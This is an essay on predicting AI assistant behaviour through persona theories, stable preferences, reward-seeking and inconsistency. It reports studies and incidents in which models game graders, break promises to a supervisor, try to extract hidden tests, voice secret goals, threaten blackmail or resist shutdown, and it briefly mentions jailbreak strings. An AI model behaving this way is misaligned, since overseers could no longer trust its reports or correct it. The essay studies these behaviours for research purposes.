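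Some of the intermediate results that pass along these links look like a plan. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found a representation of "rabbit" active before Claude had written any of the reply, which ended in "rabbit". If the service had switched to another model after the first two words, "His hunger", the new model would have read the same text but computed its own intermediate results, and might have ended the line with "habit" instead. If the conversation moves to another server running the same model, that server usually recomputes the results from the transcript and gets almost exactly the same ones, including the representation of "rabbit".

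People can also edit a conversation by going back five turns and asking a different question, or by pasting in a reply that the model never gave. Shanahan finds this hard to reconcile with the ordinary idea of a self, but it is convenient for forecasters. Unlike a psychologist studying a person, a forecaster can put a model in the same situation a thousand times without it remembering the other attempts.

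It is often unclear what a model's "I" refers to. Shanahan imagines a chatbot that says "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve". This could only be true if "I" refers to something larger than the conversation, such as a later version of the model. But if the user complains about a remark from another conversation, the same chatbot might reasonably deny having made it, using "I" to refer only to the current conversation. Shanahan sees no need to choose a single meaning.

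### Weights, a conversation or a persona

A forecaster has to decide what her forecast is about. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) compares this choice to the one biologists face with Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens growing from one root system. Each trunk is in a sense an individual, because it can be felled without felling the others, but so is the grove. A forecast about AI might concern a single conversation, a trained model, or a family of models that keeps its name through many updates. It might also concern a character, which can share one set of weights with other characters and which developers could probably recreate in a different model by fine-tuning.

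The choice affects what people conclude from a test. Kulveit imagines a model that can do arithmetic but whose default character believes it is bad at maths and always makes mistakes. Testers would report that the model can't add. That would be true of the character but not of the weights, and a user could get correct sums by prompting the model into another character.

Kulveit warns that picturing an AI as a single person can lead to two opposite errors. People may expect too much consistency and infer a lasting trait from what a model did in one contrived ethical dilemma. Or they may overlook how far separate copies can act together. Some safety schemes have one AI check another, as if the two were rivals. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard because whatever controls the left hand knows what the right is about to do. This is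 only an intuition, but it gives developers a reason to test whether a model is more lenient towards its own copies.

Beckmann and Butlin ask which of these things, if any, is a mind, and arrive at three serious candidates. The first is the virtual instance, which is a single model's part in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. The second is the stretch of a virtual instance during which one persona is active. The third is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, in every conversation where that persona appears. They define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that people can recognise again and interpret as a character.

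Their main example is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the seemingly conscious entity that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot. Researchers reproduced something like Aura by gradually turning a conversation towards the model's own experience. As they did so, the model's activations drifted away from the region typical of a helpful assistant.

This matters to a forecaster because the same model can behave very differently from one conversation to another. Suppose a model begs the user not to leave in 1% of conversations where it is the ordinary assistant and in 50% of those where it has become Aura, and that 2% of conversations reach Aura. The overall rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 2%. The company might plan around that figure, but a tester who only holds short conversations will see 1%, and a user who has spent the evening asking the model about its inner life should expect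 a rate nearer 50%.

All three rates are true of the same weights, and naming a persona or a conversation narrows the situation. A persona is the more useful shorthand if it carries over to many contexts, but it won't cover everything. Two users could tell two instances of Aura contradictory news, and each instance might believe what it was told. The persona would help a forecaster predict their tone and their claims about themselves, but the forecaster would need the transcripts to predict their beliefs about the news.

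Someone trying to predict a model's behaviour can set aside much of the dispute over minds. Defenders of the virtual instance cite Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. Most people would say he was still the same person, but those who knew him had to revise what they expected of him. The main objection to counting one persona across many conversations as one mind is that no memories connect them. That matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the next instance of Aura will behave like the last.

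It matters more whether personas have clear boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three distinct regions: the assistant, an "evil" persona and perhaps Aura. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had already become Aura and shifted the cache for the model's own past turns about 15% along the assistant direction, without changing the text. Before the edit, the model answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials. Afterwards, it called itself a language model every time. This suggests that a persona persists partly through stored activations, at least in this model, but it doesn't show a sharp border between Aura and the assistant. If they shade into each other, a forecaster would do better to treat a model's position between them as a matter of degree. If post-training ever made the assistant the only reachable persona,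 a forecast for the assistant would also be a forecast for the model.

Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, argues that people may recognise a real character without knowing what has it. Listeners can tell that an unfamiliar guitar solo sounds like David Gilmour, even when someone else is playing. Similarly, users call a reply "so Claude" even though another model or a human parodist could have written it. Loi proposes removing the brand name and the pet phrases, then testing whether people still agree on which replies to new kinds of task sound like Claude. Nobody has yet reported the result. Agreement would suggest that the character is a stable set of tendencies from which experienced users can form reasonable expectations, though they would still have to check those expectations whenever the company replaced the underlying model.

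For AI agents, even one model's weights may be too small a unit. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for AI agents, notes that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances based on multiple models. One model might write the code while another decides whether to accept it. How often the pair lets a false claim through depends on both models, so a customer who wants to know that rate has to test them together.

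## The view that an assistant is a character played by a text predictor

According to one family of theories, a language model predicts text and the assistant is a character in that text. If so, people could forecast an assistant's behaviour much as readers guess what someone in a novel will do next. This would work only if the character is reasonably stable, and the theories differ on how long it lasts. They also differ on whether anything else in the system has aims of its own.

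### From passing roles to a lasting character

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting a text well involves working out what kind of person wrote it. Someone who writes that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs, and a good prediction of her next sentence has to reflect them.

Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they conflicted. He generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict the text without author labels. A probe could identify the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it produced statements of that type 89%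 of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent view, because it contradicted itself from one article to the next. Andreas concluded that beliefs belong to whichever author the model is imitating and last only for that document.

In September 2022, a pseudonymous writer called janus published "Simulators", an essay about GPT-3 and its likely successors. According to *Janus' Simulators*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that GPT is a simulator, unlike the agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions that earlier writers on AI safety had mostly imagined. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, and its characters (simulacra) to things that happen under those laws. A character can disappear when the scene changes, and the model will simulate the character's enemy just as readily. Janus also argued that because a base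 model learns by predicting text that already exists, training never rewards it for the effects of its own output and so gives it no reason to prefer some effects to others.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates a similar view with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think a model plays its character in the same way, starting with a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They add that a model with a private notepad could write down an object and stick to it.

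"Role play with large language models" argues that a chatbot has no true self, because the underlying model has no goals and the chatbot is "role-play all the way down". On this view, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was playing a character when it threatened users with blackmail in February 2023. However, the paper is about base models and does not address what later training might change.

Jan Kulveit treated the character as more permanent in his three-layer model of December 2024. The surface layer consists of reflexes, such as stock cautious phrases, which he compares to a waiter answering "you too!" when a diner wishes him a good meal. The middle layer is the character, a stable pattern that makes some replies much more probable than others. The deepest layer, the predictive ground, models everything in the text, including the user. Deeper layers can override shallower ones. For example, Claude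 may begin stiffly on a sensitive subject and relax once the context is clear, and a novel-length prompt full of fake examples of the assistant answering harmful questions can overwhelm its character. Kulveit based the model on long conversations with chatbots, mainly Claude, and offered it as rough psychology, without a method for finding the layers inside a network.

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, agreed that the model is a simulator and the assistant one of its simulacra, but asked who had written the part. Developers started from a sparse description (helpful, honest and harmless) and left the model to fill in the rest, partly from what people were writing about chatbots. Nostalgebraist thinks they should write the character deliberately and in full. One reader replied that the character a model ends up with may not be the one its developers described, since an assistant will say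 that it wouldn't resist being shut down, while models have shown signs of doing so. The reader suggested training a model to be Abraham Lincoln, whose character was at least coherent. If the problems went away, that would suggest that developers had written the assistant badly.

These differences affect what a forecaster needs to know. If an assistant is a temporary role, she needs the transcript more than the name of the model. If Kulveit is right, she can rely on what she learned from earlier conversations, unless a prompt is long or strange enough to pull the model out of character.

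### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues drew these ideas together in February 2026 under the name "persona selection model". They make two claims:

1. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text.
2. Post-training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and it is mainly the Assistant that users deal with.

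On this view, people can largely understand the system's behaviour through the Assistant's traits. The character lasts because post-training builds those traits into the weights, but the model that plays it need not share its goals. The theory also allows the Assistant to have new skills. For example, nobody in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn in post-training that the Assistant knows it.

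To predict how training will change a model, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the reply being trained in response to the prompt. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. A person who uses those names is more likely than most to be living in the nineteenth century.

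If an assistant is a character played by a text predictor, training on descriptions of the character should shape its behavior just as training on samples of its speech does. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin speaking.

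### A prediction worked through

The rule amounts to updating on evidence. Suppose that a model gives some weight to each of three characters the Assistant might be. A developer then trains it on one example, in which a user asks for a program to store uploaded files and the Assistant supplies one that works but lets any stranger read them, without mentioning this. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of each character c is

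P(c | example) = P(c) × P(reply | prompt, c) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the characters)

All the numbers here are invented:

| Character | Weight before | Chance of giving this reply | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 90% | 0.5% | 0.0045 | 26% |
| Careless | 9% | 10% | 0.0090 | 51% |
| Malicious | 1% | 40% | 0.0040 | 23% |

The products add up to 0.0175, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. A second example of the same kind would bring the weights to about 1%, 36% and 63%. If only the malicious character talks about harming people, and does so in a fifth of conversations, the forecast rate of such talk rises from 0.2% to 4.6% after one example and 12.7% after two. This is how the theory explains emergent misalignment. It also explains why the effect goes away when the user asks for the flaw (inoculation prompting), because all three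 characters would then supply it and the reply would be no evidence about which one is speaking.

The forecast depends heavily on the third column. Plenty of well-meaning programmers write insecure code. If the careless character were as likely as the malicious one to give this reply, it would stay nine times as probable however many examples the model saw, so the probability of the malicious character could never exceed 10%. Marks and colleagues explained emergent misalignment after other researchers had discovered it, when it was easy to see which numbers would fit. They can reasonably answer that an unexplained security hole suggests malice more than ordinary sloppy code does. A forecaster could test this by prompting the base model to write as each character, counting how often each one produces the flaw, and publishing her forecast before anyone runs the training.

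Real training also doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Marks and colleagues judge the claim that fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses the base model already has to be somewhat too strong for the evidence. The weights also don't determine how the characters combine. A model that gives three characters weights of 26%, 51% and 23% might play one of them in each conversation, so that about a quarter of conversations are openly malicious, or it might always play a blend of the three, so that every conversation is slightly malicious. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be.

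### Evidence from behaviour and from inside the model

Assistants sometimes talk as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

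Marks and colleagues argue that developers didn't have to instil this human-like behaviour, because it is the default. That seems right, but some of the examples can be explained without a persona. People normally write "our ancestors" when they discuss sugar cravings, so a text predictor could pick up the phrase without representing any character. The blazer is better evidence of a persona, because it is a detail about the speaker that nobody asked for.

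In another demonstration, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips, the standard example of a dangerous AI's goal in writing about AI risk. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the model probably took the idea from what people have written about AI. But the researchers had supplied the premise that it had a secret goal, so the result doesn't show what the Assistant normally wants.

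Researchers have also tested this by changing the pretraining text. The finished assistant behaved worse when they added more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, and better when they added more descriptions of good behaviour. This is stronger evidence because the descriptions were about other AI systems and appeared before the assistant's own training began.

The internal evidence comes partly from features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. Features for sarcasm, secrecy and sycophancy are strongly active when the model reads text in which people show those traits, and adding one of these features to the activations makes the Assistant show that trait. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, researchers found a feature that is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they could raise or lower the rate of misaligned answers by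 strengthening or weakening it. Similar work on persona vectors and the Assistant Axis found that the activation directions for traits, and for being an assistant, draw on what the model learned in pretraining.

Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may overstate the support for their theory. Features that a model carries over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it develops from scratch in post-training, which would lead researchers to overlook the new ones. One study classed fewer than 1% of features as specific to the post-trained model, many of them related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. If new features are harder to recognise, the true share could be higher, and the missing features could include some very important ones.

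### Odd errors, contradictions and meaningless strings

Assistants sometimes behave unlike any person or fictional character. Models with advanced mathematical skills have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Researchers have also used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it.

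Marks and colleagues answer that the model is still trying to play the Assistant but doing it badly. Similarly, a character in a story may say that water boils at 50°C because the writer doesn't know better. They suggest that Haiku may be combining two conflicting traits it associates with the Assistant: knowing arithmetic well and tending to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about it. They compare the gibberish to what a story's author might write when drunk.

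With replies like these, a defender could explain away almost anything, by counting behavior that fits the character as support for the theory and behavior that doesn't as the model's mistake. A defender could also say that the model has stopped playing the Assistant altogether, as Marks and colleagues think happens in some cases. In one such case, users asked a chatbot to repeat the word "company" over and over, and it eventually began to produce what looked like passages of pretraining text.

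Researchers could test these replies, however. If the model's own limits cause the error about 9.11, the model should make the same error when it plays a mathematics professor. If the bias towards "no" is a trait of the Assistant, it should weaken when the model plays another character. The researchers who found the gibberish were searching for strings that make a reply start with something like "Sure, here's", and a model that has started a reply that way tends to continue in the same way. So if the reply had to start differently, most of the effect should disappear. Marks and colleagues also say that an error would count against their view if it served a purpose outside the story, as if an author were using the numbers in a character's speech to send coded messages.

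Single mistakes are therefore poor tests of the theory. A better test is to use it to predict which way a given piece of training will move a trait, and to write the prediction down before seeing the result.

### Tests since February 2026

The claim that personas come from pretraining has held up best. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for traits from copies of a model saved early in pretraining. Adding those directions to the activations of the finished assistant still changed the same traits, so post-training had not replaced the directions with new ones. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could read emotion from base models as accurately as from post-trained ones. The paper presents this as direct support for the theory, but the support is weaker than that because most theories would predict that a model learns about emotions from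 human writing.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained a model on material about the desired persona from the first token. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on ConstitutionEval, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared after post-training. This fits the two claims well, since pretraining seems to supply the character and post-training seems to bring it out. It also counts against forecasting an assistant's behavior by testing its base model, because the two base models scored nearly the same.

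The evidence on selection is more mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment that compared training on data written in character with training on advice that was merely wrong. The in-character data produced stronger misalignment that generalised more widely, as the theory predicts. But the experiment found only a correlation between persona directions and misalignment, because nobody altered the directions to see whether the behaviour changed.

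Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Training on misaligned data had strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features for being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened single features in well-behaved models, the models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. By altering features, they could also return misaligned models to a nearly normal rate of misaligned answers.

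Vetter and colleagues then asked whether ordinary human writing could produce emergent misalignment, and found that relevant subject matter was not enough. The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of a language model, also played an important part. This is awkward for the theory that a model learns from what a text implies about character. Its defenders could reply that a nasty passage is evidence about the Assistant only if it reads like a chatbot's reply. That is plausible, but a forecaster would then need to know which texts a model will treat as evidence about the Assistant, and the theory doesn't give her a way to work that out.

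Training may also damage the model's ability to play characters in general. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which models filled in questionnaires while playing various people. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the models gave more extreme ratings in every role and answered less consistently when they repeated a question in the same role. Inside Qwen3-235B, the personas differed along fewer dimensions than before. If fine-tuning had only selected a different character for the Assistant, the model could still play the other roles as well as before, so a forecaster who knew only that the Assistant had turned malicious would not have expected this decline.

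### What might stand behind the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They describe a range of views about whether the language model has agency of its own, roughly meaning preferences about the future and the ability to act on them.

The "masked shoggoth" view is at one end of the range. It takes its name from a popular cartoon that depicts the language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up the Assistant as a friendly mask. On this view, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. In an unfamiliar situation it might stop playing the Assistant, and then even a forecaster who understood the Assistant perfectly would fail to predict its behavior.

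At the other end is the view that the model is like an operating system or a simulation engine, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. Post-training might add something simple to the model, such as a filter on sexual content, but only personas pursue goals. If this view is right, a forecaster who understood the Assistant would have little else to worry about apart from bugs.

The "router" view, which lies between these, holds that post-training gives the model a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to play. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics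 come up. Bob doesn't know who won, so the system would deceive the user without any persona lying, and a researcher who looked for signs of lying in the activations might find none. Similarly, a company that trains for engagement could end up with a router that picks whichever persona keeps each user talking, even if no persona has that aim.

The model might also be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually turns bad, as Walter White does in *Breaking Bad*. The Assistant would not be planning this change, so even an accurate account of its present intentions wouldn't reveal it to a forecaster.

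Some evidence comes from giving post-trained models text that isn't formatted as a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. A base model would do much the same. The output showed no sign of a creature with its own agenda, which counts against the strong shoggoth view, although a model with a hidden agenda might not reveal it in response to such a request.

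A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the text predictor is a neutral engine. The user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if it came up tails, and broke off just before the result. The model was completing the user's words rather than speaking as the Assistant, yet it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, the post-trained model clearly favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. The model may have preferences of its own that match the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything it writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the result shows which explanation is right. In either case, a forecaster should expect some of the Assistant's dispositions to appear even when the model is writing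 someone else's words.

### Whether heavier training will outgrow the character

Janus argues that a text predictor has no reason to care about the effects of its output. This argument applies to pretraining, but reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results of its answers. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate and therefore no persona. Enough of this training might produce the same kind of agency in a language model.

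Marks and colleagues give two reasons why this may not have happened yet. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. The second is that a model that can already simulate people pursuing many different goals has little need to develop a new way of pursuing them, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one study, language models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining text, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues also report that their theory didn't seem to become a weaker guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they base this on the impressions of people who work with the models every day and offer no measurements.

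*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the theory as roughly true of current models but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. Its example is a robot that wants to make coffee and has a baby between it and the coffee machine. A kind persona can affect which plans the model generates and which it chooses. But the process of generating and comparing plans isn't part of any persona, and reinforcement learning makes that process more powerful. A model trained far enough would face choices that no character in its pretraining text faced, so it would have to extrapolate what a kind superintelligence would do. Repeated rewards for solving programming and maths problems are nothing like the way a person grows up.

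One reader of the essay replied that the motives training had reinforced would mostly persist as a model became superintelligent, so it wouldn't suddenly notice the change and start guessing how to behave. On this view, the danger would come from existing flaws that the model had been too weak to act on. Another reader pointed out that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example of a kind superintelligence to imitate either.

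Careful study of today's Assistant should remain a good guide to the next few generations of models if the reply is right, but if the essay is right, forecasts based on character should get worse as reinforcement learning increases, even on tasks where the Assistant still sounds the same. Marks and colleagues suggest that personas could matter less if developers train models for work unlike anything a person does, such as running equipment in hundreds of factories or interpreting raw data from industrial sensors.

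## Rival views: stable preferences, reward-seeking and inconsistency

Instead of thinking of the assistant as a character, a forecaster could suppose that the model has preferences that stay much the same across situations, or that it does whatever it expects to score well. She could also suspect that many of its failures serve no aim, in which case looking for a motive would be a waste of time.

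### Stable preferences

Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. No such numbers exist for someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such numbers exist for language models. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. The models could answer only "A" or "B".

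Models don't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions and treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two means are the same.

Suppose every variance is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. Suppose also that a model chooses a horse over a kayak in 84% of cases, and the kayak over $10 in 69% of cases. The horse's mean utility is then 1.0 above the kayak's, and the kayak's is 0.5 above the money's. The horse is therefore 1.5 above the money, and the formula predicts that the model will choose the horse over the money in 93% of cases. If it chose the horse in only half of them, no means and variances would fit all three results.

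This formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and juice, whereas coin flips would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typos to them or placed them after long software logs.

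The best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model never stated that rate. Mazeika and colleagues calculated it by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the model's utilities for saving N people from each country, then finding how many Americans had the same utility as one Japanese person. If both countries have the same a, the rate is e raised to the power (difference in b) / a. When the curve is shallow, a fairly mild preference can produce a large exchange rate. If a = 0.2, for example, a difference of only 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one, but with the variances used above, the same difference means that the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time.

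The leaning may also depend on the format of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued lives from all countries equally when it could give a neutral answer, and ranked them only when it had to choose. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and they did so between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

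Mazeika and colleagues have a good answer to a related worry, that models favour whichever option comes first. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders. But it always picked the money when the sum was $10,000, and always picked the car when the sum was $1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference, so they average over both orders, which counts it as a 50–50 split. This improved the fit for many models.

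That answer deals with order but not with the missing neutral option. A model can lean one way when it has to choose and still call the options equal when that answer is allowed. Both are real dispositions, and a forecaster needs to know which condition is closer to the model's job. An agent that sorts a queue has to put someone first, whereas a chatbot that gives advice can say the options are equal.

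Evidence on other changes of format is mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices depended on the economic content of a menu, not on its irrelevant features. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) had six models judge flights, apartments and hotels on behalf of a person with stated tastes. If a model estimates that one flight is worth $300 to the person and another $240, it should also estimate that a $60 price difference would make the person indifferent between them. The models' answers to the two types of question persistently disagreed.

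In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, in which 20 models had to start on whatever task they picked. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models tended to choose the shorter one more often if the task was tedious (alphabetical sorting) than if it was creative (writing metaphors). The difference was larger in more capable models. All 20 models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear.

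Even so, a model may rank outcomes consistently without working any harder for the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted about 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding a plain appeal to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. The models' work got worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring the sponsor.

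A forecaster can therefore use a fitted utility function to predict which of two options a model will pick when asked, but she has little reason to expect the model to work better to get that option. Even when predicting choices, she should compare her forecast with one based on other models, since Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities. In Wang and colleagues' data, two models' rankings of question types typically had a correlation of about 0.79.

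### Reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning relies on a grader, usually a program, to score a model's answers. A model might learn to do what its developers wanted the grader to reward, or it might learn to work out what the grader actually rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

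Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that serves its users, because the two behave identically whenever the grader and the users want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues created a conflict by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides to change what each copy believed. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader favours single quotation marks in code and users favour double ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then wrote ordinary code. If the model serves users, each copy should use the marks it believes users like. If it seeks reward, each should use the marks it believes the grader likes.

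The researchers did not put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and act on what it thinks the testers want. They also had to describe two conflicting preferences. In early trials, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it only that EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and adopted the style.

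They measure the result as a difference in log-odds. If R is the share of programs with single quotation marks,

gap = log-odds of R (grader wants single, users want double) − log-odds of R (grader wants double, users want single)

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. To check the method on models with known leanings, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open-weight model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

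They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set any two of the other three against each other, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. So the shift toward the grader was not just a result of the model absorbing documents better or becoming more obedient to authority in general.

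A further experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

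| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 9% is more informative than the 87%, because the late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task.

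These results don't measure how strongly the released o3, or any other released model, seeks reward. The four versions were snapshots from partway through development, and later safety training might reduce the tendency or merely teach the model what graders want in safety tests. The trend comes from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. Fine-tuning could also have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models before and after fine-tuning on unrelated prompts. They also cite evidence that released models game their graders. In one evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract information about a hidden test suite, and it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested with that setup. But a model could learn to cheat as a narrow trick, without any general interest in its grader.

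Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show why the model tries to please the grader. It might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to keep training from changing another of its goals. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least comparably plausible. These motives lead to the same behaviour while a grader is watching. Once no grader can affect the model, a model that was protecting another goal has no reason to keep pleasing graders, while one that simply wants approval has no approval left to seek. A forecaster who knows only the size of the gap can't predict what either would do.

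### Inconsistency

Both accounts so far treat bad behaviour as a means to something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models instead fail in a different way each time. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error (each summed over all the questions). It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

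An answer to a multiple-choice question can be written as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the rest. If the correct answer is A, and a model picks A in 40% of runs and B, C and D in 20% each, its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The squared distance between a wrong answer and the correct one is 2, and 60% of runs give a wrong answer, so the average squared error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The variance is therefore 1.2 − 0.48 = 0.72, which is 60% of the error. The table compares this model with three other invented ones.

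| Answers over many runs (A is correct) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

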